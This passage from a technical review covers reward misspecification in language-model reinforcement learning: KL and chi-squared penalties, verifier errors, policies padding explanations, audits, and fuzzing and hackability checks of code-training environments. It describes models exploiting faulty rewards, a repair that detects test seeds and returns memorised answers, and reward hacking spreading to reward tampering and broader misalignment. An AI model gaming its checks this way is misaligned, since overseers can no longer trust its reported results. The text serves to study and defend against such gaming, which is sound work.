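Most language-model training uses the KL divergence as its penalty instead. Making an output certain when it had a probability of 1% gives a KL divergence of 4.6 and a $\chi^2$ of 99. If the output had a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is only three times as large, at 13.8, but $\chi^2$ is about a million. A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore penalizes a policy much more heavily for concentrating on one rare exploit. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that the policies reach as well as their actions. They report that policies trained with this form of penalty achieved a higher true reward than the base policy in all their test environments, including training from human feedback.

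When the result is applied to group-relative training on text, the relevant correlation is between the proxy and the true reward within each prompt, because this training compares only outputs for the same prompt. A proxy might correlate well with correctness overall because it scores easy questions high and hard ones low, yet fail to distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. Estimating the within-prompt correlation requires true rewards for at least a sample of outputs.

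### Errors that help

An error in the reward can also speed up learning. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that gives each output a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where changing one output's logit does not affect the others, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. The probability of a common output with a fairly good reward can therefore grow faster than that of a rare output with the best reward.

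Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, and the mediocre output's logit initially grows 26 times as fast as the best output's. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average approaches 0.8, and the best output has only a small advantage and a tiny probability. If a faulty verifier gives the mediocre output −1 instead, only the best output has a reward above the average, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

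The analysis sorts errors by their effect:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad output |
| A common bad output scores above average but below the best one | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the output is one of the best |
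| An output with very low starting probability has a wrong score | Benign for a limited training time |
| A common mediocre output has a low score | Can be beneficial |

The proof covers a limited training time, and the starting probability below which an exploit counts as harmless shrinks exponentially as that time gets longer. Real training also uses a small sample of outputs, so one lucky near-empty answer can receive a large group-relative advantage. The result agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies often miss rare flaws, but it does not guarantee that a long run will miss them.

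Experiments by Shang and colleagues are directly relevant to coverage rewards. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if the answer followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, it could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases with unequal difficulty, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so difficulty alone does not determine which reward is better.

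The researchers also tried to predict from the theory which reward model would train the best policy. Their modified accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking if every output that should rank lower scores below the policy's average. In tests on 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in simulated true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This may be partly because the theory assumes one prompt, exact updates and a very simple policy.

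### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition under which errors in right-or-wrong rewards do harm. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The analysis is for a verifier that accepts every right output and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of right outputs is $p(1-q)$.

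Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of outputs and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all outputs are right. If training raises acceptance to 60% and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to 30%, then 42% of all outputs are right and training has helped. If that share rises to 40% instead, only 36% of all outputs are right, although the reward has gone up by the same amount.

In general, correctness falls at any moment when

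$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because accepted outputs are increasingly wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs.

Right and wrong accepted outputs earn the same reward, so what makes the wrong share grow? With one output of each kind in the simplified policy from the previous analysis, the more common of the two gains on the other, because its logit grows in proportion to its probability. A real model's outputs also share parameters. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of accepted wrong outputs, right outputs and rejected outputs. The wrong share grows when

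$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted outputs over right ones. For instance, learning the expected format might favour an empty but well-formed answer even more than a correct one. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

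Moya and colleagues tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned a full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers the verifier accepts, and 40% answers it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

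Moya and colleagues prove that the record of such a run, consisting of the prompts, outputs, verifier rewards and policy updates, is the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. No monitor that uses only this record is therefore guaranteed to detect the errors, and no correction based only on it is guaranteed to reduce them without losing right outputs. Additional knowledge of the task removes this limit, for example when someone reads the digits that the verifier ignores.

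Their remedy uses *audits*, which supply the true label for some accepted outputs. Each update combines the usual training step with a correction:

1. An audit identifies wrong outputs among those that the verifier accepted.
2. The program finds the change in the model's parameters that would make those outputs less probable.
3. It removes any part of that change that would speed up or slow down the growth in the overall acceptance rate.
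4. It adds the rest to the usual update.

The correction does not change the growth in acceptance, so any probability it takes from accepted wrong outputs goes to right ones. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer led to 97.2% correctness, and auditing a quarter led to 95.2%.

Those results come from one small task in which the same flaw appeared in every prompt and accepted wrong answers were common from the start. Audits are less likely to find a rare exploit. The proof requires exact updates and a strong enough correction, and its main version needs audits that cover every accepted error. If the verifier rejects some right outputs, as the keyword rule rejects paraphrases, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decrease. If the text does not determine the intended state, the audit has to examine the state as well.

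### The same fault without changing the weights

These errors can also arise without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, best-of-n selection and *prompt optimisation*, where a search procedure repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions to raise a score. In one production system, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

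Wahi also works through an exact example with five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

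The average true reward starts at 0.31. Three mathematical procedures stand in for the methods. The first can move probability freely between outputs, as flexible training might. The second is best-of-n. The third can shift probabilities in only one fixed pattern and by a limited amount, as a short prompt might. Wahi's formulas give the figures for free movement and best-of-n under proxy B, and the best figure for the limited shift under proxy A.

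| Procedure | Best true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement of probability | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to 4,096 samples | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited shift | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, best-of-n works best with 8 samples. With more, it selects output e increasingly often. The limited shift is protected because it cannot concentrate on e. Under proxy B, the exploit is already common, so the same limit gives almost no protection, and best-of-n lowers the true reward to 0.18 with only two samples.

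Limiting the distance from the starting policy limits the additional error. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the gap between the average proxy and true rewards can change by at most $M\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. This bound applies to all three methods, but limiting the number of edits to a prompt does not limit $K$, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour completely. A policy that has moved further is also not always worse. In another of Wahi's examples, one set of policies reaches about 20 times as far in KL divergence as another but allows a smaller gap, because its policies move probability away from the overrated output.

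The paper reports no new experiments with language models, and real prompts do not shift probabilities in one fixed pattern. Its calculations show that none of the three methods is inherently safe, and that where the error occurs matters as much as which method is used. They don't show which method finds more exploits in practice.

### Does learned exploitation spread to other tasks?

An exploit can spread because it works on many prompts, as near-empty answers do. An exploit written into a shared prompt also affects every later input that uses that prompt. More seriously, a model trained on one faulty reward may start to behave badly on tasks where that fault does not exist.

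Training can strengthen an exploit that a model already knows. Moya and colleagues cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found in *Countdown-Code* that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking learned in earlier fine-tuning. The digit experiment is an example of this. A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data could therefore do disproportionate harm if the later reward also accepts them.

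According to Moya and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) also found that learned reward hacking can extend to *reward tampering*, where a model interferes with the process that computes its reward, or to broader misalignment. This shows that such spread is possible, but not that every faulty extractor causes it. The leaky test suites described earlier, for example, raised the training reward without teaching the policy any general way to exploit them.

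Part of what spreads may be an ability that develops before the exploitation is visible. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, models can learn to predict what the tests will accept, and how that differs from a correct solution, while they still rarely exploit the difference. The strength of this ability helps forecast when exploitation will begin and how severe it will be. If the tests change, the model can apply the ability to whatever weakness remains, and the ability can persist even when a correct reward suppresses the exploitation. Models in which it is stronger also tend to be more misaligned outside coding, although this correlation does not establish causation. The same may not happen with a simple keyword rule, which a policy can exploit without predicting anything. Where it does, repairing the extractor partway through training would remove the reward for one exploit but leave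 the model better prepared to find another.

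## What happens in training when the true reward is known?

Answers to sums and digit puzzles can be checked exactly, but most earlier experiments on longer texts used another model's ratings as the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can check whether an explanation names the real reasons for a decision. They trained the same language model with the exact reward and with seven faulty verifiers, and recorded the true reward of every output during training. The study is a preprint and covers one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

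### Explaining why a request was blocked

The decisions come from a *gate*, a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests, such as sending an email. Each request has ten features: the tool, the level of access, the target domain, three flags for personal, credential and financial data, the user's authentication level and role, the declared intent, and the number of earlier violations. These features can combine to form 124,416 different requests. The gate applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. The language model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation.

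A set of features is *sufficient* if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. The program has the gate's decision for every possible request, so it can check all 1,024 subsets of the ten features and list every minimal sufficient reason.

A companion paper with the same ten features, *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), gives a full example. An analyst's agent tries to email personal data and credentials to a public website. The user also looks suspicious, with no authentication, two earlier violations and a declared destructive intent. The only minimal reason for blocking the request has three features: the tool, the domain and the credentials. Any request with those three values is blocked, even one from an administrator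 with a clean record.

### The exact reward

The exact reward is the F1 score introduced earlier, less the penalties for excessive length and a wrong decision. Its precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

where $E$ is the set of cited features that a rule-based extractor finds, $U$ is the set of features in at least one minimal reason, and $m$ runs over the minimal reasons.

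This reward is exact about the gate, but it still depends on an extractor, which the researchers checked against a language model, not human readers. The formula also does not score what the explanation says about the features. One output named two different rules and said the gate allows such requests by default, yet its true reward was 0.60.

The formula also doesn't always require a minimal answer. If the role and domain form one minimal reason, and the intent and domain form another, an explanation that cites all three features gets full marks. This will not be rare, since the companion paper found more than one minimal reason for 52% of the requests to its gate.

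### Seven faulty verifiers

Each faulty verifier changes one part of the exact reward:

- *Outcome-only* checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- *Sufficiency* measures how far the cited features force the decision.
- *Recall-only* keeps $R$ and drops $P$.
- *Extraction noise* flips each feature between cited and not cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
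- *Coarse categories* treat related features as one, so citing personal data earns credit when the real reason was credentials.
- *Outdated gate* computes the reasons from a gate with one rule missing.
- *Judging model* uses Claude Haiku as the extractor in place of the fixed rules.

The table shows how invented explanations of the blocked email score under the exact reward and the first three faulty ones. Every explanation states the right decision and is short enough to avoid the penalties.

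| Features cited | Exact | Outcome-only | Sufficiency | Recall-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, domain, credentials | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Domain, credentials | 0.80 | 1 | below 1 | 0.67 |
| Tool, domain, credentials and five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| None | 0 | 1 | below 1 | 0 |

In the third row, three of the eight cited features matter, so precision is 3/8 = 0.375, recall is 1.0 and F1 is 0.55. The sufficiency verifier gives full marks because a set that forces the decision still forces it after any addition. The padded explanation therefore gets the same score as the perfect one, and a higher score than the second row, which leaves out a feature. A model that cannot reliably identify which features matter can raise its reward by citing more features.

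### Results of the first runs

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on example explanations. Each run was small, with 150 steps and a group of eight outputs per step, or 1,200 outputs in all. The researchers then scored 96 explanations of decisions by four gates that the policy had never seen. The average true reward was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The last column compares the first 20 steps with the last 20.

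| Verifier used in training | Final true reward | Steps without signal | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
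| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Outdated gate | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Judging model | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The two runs with the exact reward differ by 0.067, so smaller differences between single runs mean little. Five of the rows for faulty verifiers come from one run each.

**Padding.** With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to cite more features, and its explanations became less accurate. In the first run, the verifier's average score on the unseen gates was 0.940, while the true reward was 0.667. One late output attributed a block to eight features, including the user's role and earlier violations, when only three mattered. It had the same scores as the third row of the invented example. The recall-only verifier had a similar effect, with a score of 0.974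 and a true reward of 0.692. In all three runs, the explanations became shorter as they cited more features, from 65 words to 57 in one case, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

A reward is *saturated* when nearly every output gets the maximum. The outcome-only reward saturated almost immediately because the prompt contains the decision and the model only has to repeat it. Of the 150 steps, 137 gave no signal, which by the formula for identical rewards in a group corresponds to a model that states the right decision about 98.9% of the time. The final true reward of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting value, so in this run the policy missed an improvement but did not measurably get worse.

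Existing remedies for groups of outputs that all receive the same reward would not have helped much here. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including replacing those groups, as *DAPO* does, and deriving advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Replacement groups would contain some outputs with the wrong decision, so the model would learn more about stating the decision, but neither method adds information about the reasons.

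**Noise.** With ten features, extraction noise of 15% per feature alters the extracted list in about 80% of outputs, so it is much harsher than a 15% chance of reversing a right-or-wrong verdict, as in the noise studies on maths. The final true reward fell as the noise increased, and at 30% it was as low as with the sufficiency verifier. The two failures would still look different to a developer, because the noisy verifier's average training score at the end of the 30% run was 0.456, well below the true reward, while the sufficiency verifier's scores were nearly perfect.

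The harm from noise also depended on the training settings. In earlier runs with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update, 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083. But training on the exact reward also failed under those settings, ending at 0.401 on one seed, so noise was only part of the cause. Both figures come from only eight test explanations.

**The outdated gate and the coarse categories did little or no harm.** The outdated gate scored outputs far too low, yet the policy did about as well as with the exact reward. The gate still ranked outputs nearly correctly, and the overall level of the scores doesn't matter in group-relative training. Coarse categories did slightly worse in one of two runs.

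### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Arunkumar and colleagues wanted to predict these outcomes from the verifier alone. They wrote test explanations from templates, so they knew exactly which features each one cited. Each of the 60 requests had six kinds of explanation: a complete minimal reason, half of one, all ten features, no features, the wrong decision, and only irrelevant features.

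*Selection error* is the probability that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting only pairs whose true rewards differ. A tied score counts as half an error. In the example above, the sufficiency verifier makes a full error when it scores the padded explanation above the one with two features, and half an error when it gives the padded and perfect explanations the same score. The outcome-only verifier gives equal scores to the two explanations in most pairs, so its selection error is close to 0.5.

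The *gap* is the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is *optimistic* if its average gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative.

The table compares these measurements with the loss in true reward, which is the final score with the exact reward minus the final score with the faulty verifier. The last column comes from a later replication with the same language model in different software.

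| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Loss, first runs | Loss, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 | 0.010, 0.019 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 | 0.024, 0.001 |
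| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |
| Outdated gate | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 | −0.006, −0.013 |
| Judging model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 | – |

In the first runs, verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm, and all the others caused a loss of at least 0.15. The type of harm differed with the sign of the gap. The policy padded its answers under two optimistic verifiers and stopped learning under the third, while the pessimistic verifiers with high selection error mostly wasted training. Selection error and the sign of the gap predicted harm better here than initial error rates did for Egashira and colleagues, who found those rates unreliable, although the tasks are very different.

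At the start of training, the judging model gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, so the researchers expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge's selection error was low, and the policy ended at 0.865. The judge overrated the policy's own outputs and underrated the test explanations, so whether it appears to score too high or too low depends on which texts a developer uses to measure it.

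Selection error, which is close to one minus pairwise accuracy (the usual measure of a reward model), doesn't measure how often the verifier gives the policy anything to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives likely outputs nearly equal scores. In one of their experiments, training on such a reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that misranked at least a third of the policy's output pairs.

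Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied the selection error $s$ by the share of steps $u$ in which rewards varied, a quantity that *SCOPE-RL* (2026) also defines, for prompts instead of steps. They fitted the loss as

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and $0.77$ for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ and $u = 0.547$, which gives a loss of 0.207 against an actual loss of 0.204. For the outcome-only run, the formula gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.158.

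The researchers conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much harm as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking that reaches the policy (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). That conclusion depends heavily on $u$. The sufficiency verifier and 15% noise have similar selection errors and caused similar losses, but the optimistic verifier counts as worse because it caused its loss in little more than half as many updates. Fitting the published figures to selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Without the outcome-only run, the optimistic slope rises to about 1.0.

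The researchers measured the selection errors in the table after the runs had finished and took $u$ from the complete runs, so the fit is also not a forecast of these runs. They suggest estimating $u$ from a short trial run, but a reward can saturate later in training.

### What the replication confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and wrote down most of their predictions in files before the relevant runs. They varied the random seed, numerical precision, amount of initial fine-tuning and number of trainable parameters, and also used a second model, Phi-3.5-mini.

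Training with the sufficiency verifier caused a loss in all ten main comparisons, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven. In every comparison, the policy also cited more features than its counterpart trained with the exact reward. But when one pair of Phi runs continued to 300 steps, the difference was −0.011, with a standard error of 0.037, so longer training did not produce a clear loss in that pair.

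The size of the loss did not replicate. In the new runs it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the first runs. The original formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first new sufficiency run, but the actual loss was 0.084. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula predicted 0.389, but the actual loss was 0.033.

The exact reward produced an average of 0.871 in the first runs but 0.797 on the first seed of the closest replication, which accounts for a little over half of the difference between the losses. The policy trained with the sufficiency verifier also ended higher in the replication, at about 0.71 instead of 0.65. The researchers tested the number of trainable parameters and two kinds of numerical precision as possible causes, but none explained the difference.

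They also report that a better starting model makes padding more harmful. More initial fine-tuning of Phi raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087, but with standard errors of 0.039 and 0.031, the difference is only about 1.4 combined standard errors. More initial fine-tuning did not clearly increase the loss for Qwen.

Noise was much less harmful in the replication, where 15% noise caused a loss of less than 0.02. The recall-only verifier did more harm than the sufficiency verifier, so leaving out precision was harmful in both sets of runs. The estimated ratio between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). This gives some support for the direction of the asymmetry on the researchers' chosen measure, but its size is very uncertain.

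### Padding that the total score hides

The researchers then tested the models from the first runs on five real access policies from public software, none of which were used in training. The table gives averages over 80 decisions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| After initial fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Exact reward, first seed | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
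| Exact reward, second seed | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Sufficiency verifier | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model trained with the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature, and its recall was clearly higher than the original model's. It also had the highest F1, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen the padded explanations. None of the differences in F1 were large enough to rule out chance.

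Padding lowers F1 less when a gate has few features. Suppose a gate has three features and two of them decide the outcome. Citing all three gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, while citing only one of the two that matter gives an F1 of 0.67. If the gate had ten features, citing all of them would give an F1 of 0.33. The researchers describe the result as damage that carried over to real policies, but this model did at least as well as the others by the formula they treat as the true reward. Whether the padding counts as harm depends on whether the designer wants a high F1 or a short list of real reasons.

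Training directly on real policies produced no clear result. The minimal reasons had only one or two features, and the original model already scored 0.759. Even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 training steps had no signal, and the sufficiency verifier's loss was 0.033 with a standard error of 0.043.

### Padding without any verifier error

In the companion paper, the model does not see the gate's rules. It can ask the gate up to 30 questions, either about an altered request or about whether a set of features is sufficient, and then submits a list of features. The program reads the list directly and scores it without error. The first reward was

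$$0.25R + 0.15P + 0.25\,[\text{sufficient}] + 0.20\,[\text{minimal}]$$

plus 0.15 for submitting an answer in time and minus a small charge for each altered request. The terms in square brackets are 1 if true and 0 otherwise. Within 25 steps, the share of minimal answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2.0, while the reward rose by 0.012.

This happens because of the weights. If the only minimal reason has three features, leaving one out lowers the reward by 0.53, but adding an irrelevant one lowers it by only 0.24. A model that is sure of two features and unsure about a third therefore gains on average by including the third if it has more than about a 31% chance of being right. The verifier made no mistakes, so the problem was entirely in how the formula combined correct measurements.

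A revised reward gave half its weight to minimal answers and penalized each surplus feature, which raised that threshold to just under 50%. It stopped rewarding doubtful guesses but did not reliably improve the model. In the first run, the share of minimal answers on test requests went from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance. In a second run, from a separately trained starting model, the share fell to 6%. In a third, the starting model was already so accurate that the rewards were identical in all 21 steps, so the model never changed.

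## How can a reward be tested and tied more closely to the state?

The program that computes a reward will score any text, including texts whose proper score is obvious. A developer can therefore find many faults before a policy does. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Score constructed outputs with each term of the reward, and with the total.
2. Attack the whole verifier, repair it, and test the repairs.
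3. Where a program can run the output or look up its claims, reward the result instead of the wording.
4. During training, track measures that are not part of the reward, and decide in advance what will stop the run.

### Constructed outputs

Useful test outputs include an empty answer, a padded one, a paraphrase, a contradiction and a correct answer in an odd format. Rangapur and colleagues tested all 34 terms of their document-transcription reward on constructed answers and drew three rules from the results:

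- A term that finds nothing to compare must give no credit. When such terms gave a fixed middle score instead, an empty answer earned 25% of the total.
- A term for reading order must also check that the output contains something, since an empty list can never be out of order.
- A term that counts items or reads their labels must also check where they are, or an output can score well with everything misplaced.

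The event-extraction term that gave full credit for four weddings in place of four arrests would fail a test of placement.

A penalty needs to be tested on outputs that omit the item it applies to. If the reward penalised only tables with unclosed tags, a model would lose less reward by omitting a table than by cutting it short. Rangapur and colleagues therefore also penalise tables that have far fewer rows than expected.

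The total reward needs testing too, because small bonuses can add up. *A-RSI* (2026), which trains a model on tasks generated during training, built seven versions of the answer to each of 1,000 tasks and scored all 7,000 with the reward functions used in training. The versions included right and wrong answers, answers without the required box, and answers that ended in different ways. The bonuses for format and proper ending could not raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's, provided the reference and the answer checker were correct. Ranking constructed outputs like this also measures the verifier's selection error.

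Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran 28 attacks on a reward for a model that reasons in Greek when the question is in Greek. One attack used fluent Greek filler with no calculation, and another used the same filler at ten times the length. Others filled the text with numbers for the extractor to pick up or hid English text in code blocks. The tests exposed three exploits in the draft reward, which had given the filler full marks. The researchers then made several reward terms depend on whether the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the final answer. They did not set a minimum length because longer filler would satisfy it.

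These tests cannot detect a training program that calls the reward incorrectly. In a pilot run, one term of the reward never received the instruction it was supposed to check, so it scored zero without raising an error. The training program now does not start if the data for that term contain no instructions, and after the run it checks that the instructions reached the reward.

### Fuzzing a verifier

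Hand-written tests cover only the faults a developer thinks of. *Fuzzing* is a software-testing method that generates many altered inputs and looks for failures. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to verifiers for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls (structured requests from a model to other software). A loose verifier and a strict one both check each altered model output, and the developer inspects those that only the loose one accepts.

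Ray deliberately put bugs into the loose verifiers, so their false positive rates don't describe verifiers in real use. The effect of each repair is more informative. The table gives the false positive rate at the start and after each repair.

| Verifier | Start | Successive repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictory answers: 23%. Tighten the numeric tolerance: 0%. |
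| Tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%. Check the argument values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject duplicate fields: 12%. Reject any surrounding text: 0%. |
| Programs | 55% | Check the returned value, not printed text: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0%. |

Rejecting contradictory answers removed no errors, but the marker requirement may already have excluded those cases. Applying the repairs in a different order could give different results.

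Ray also tested existing libraries. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic outputs, and all 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong outputs and all 40 right ones, though it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third library, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could parse none of them. A false positive rate of zero therefore means little unless we also know what share of the outputs the verifier could parse.

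The tests ran in Python on a local machine without a GPU and did not involve training a language model. Simple searches over a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit in the loose arithmetic verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. This shows how quickly a search finds a bug when one of the templates already exploits it, but not how often a language model would write such an answer.

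### Auditing training environments

An *environment* for training a model to program typically consists of a piece of software, a description of a fault in it, and tests that a repair must pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write repairs that pass the tests without fixing the fault. Each model received the description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct repair. A program then ran each passing repair and the correct one on the same 6 to 12 inputs and recorded any difference in behaviour.

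With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22%) accepted a repair that behaved differently from the correct one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 58%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Some of the differences may be harmless. The rates drop to 8% and 22% if we count only differences on inputs mentioned in the description.

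Comparing the behaviour matters because a repair that passes the tests may be correct. Without that comparison, the first rate would have been 29%, because three tasks accepted only the correct repair. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the correct repair, 31% of its attacks that passed the tests were that same repair.

Rajan then examined data used to fine-tune a programming model. Every repair in the data had passed its tests. The program could compare 873 of them with the correct repair. Of these, 19% behaved differently on a case in the description, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. One repair checked for the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a table. No person labelled these cases.

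Changes to the tests also need to be tested. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 62% of those that gave a clear result rejected the correct repair. Adding them to a reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In one run, a judging model rated 7 of 8 faulty tasks as fixed by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. In later work, Rajan kept a test only if the correct repair passed it and the wrong one failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs.

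The checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model calls, and those on the fine-tuning data cost $45.88, plus some computing time. Rajan used another check that needed no language model. It corrupted correct outputs for scientific tasks in known ways, such as by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran them through the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. An attacking agent had completed four of those five tasks and found no exploit, so the two methods find different faults. Corrupting correct answers would also work for text, by changing a name, a number or a "not".

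An audit measures what a verifier accepts, which doesn't show what a policy will learn. According to Rajan, the faulty test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which had about 3 tests per task instead of about 105, changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points.

### Running the output

If a program can execute the output, the reward can depend on what the output does. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn a description of a business problem into an optimisation model, which consists of a quantity to maximise or minimise and a set of constraints. The language model also writes code that passes the optimisation model to a *solver*, a program that finds the best solution. It can run and revise its code several times before giving a final answer.

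The reward is 1 if the final code produces an objective value, such as the maximum profit, within 0.001 of the reference. Using the format for running code adds 0.1, and putting the final code in the required format adds 0.2. With the same tools, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 42 industrial problems from 19% to 68%, measured by a similar comparison of objective values.

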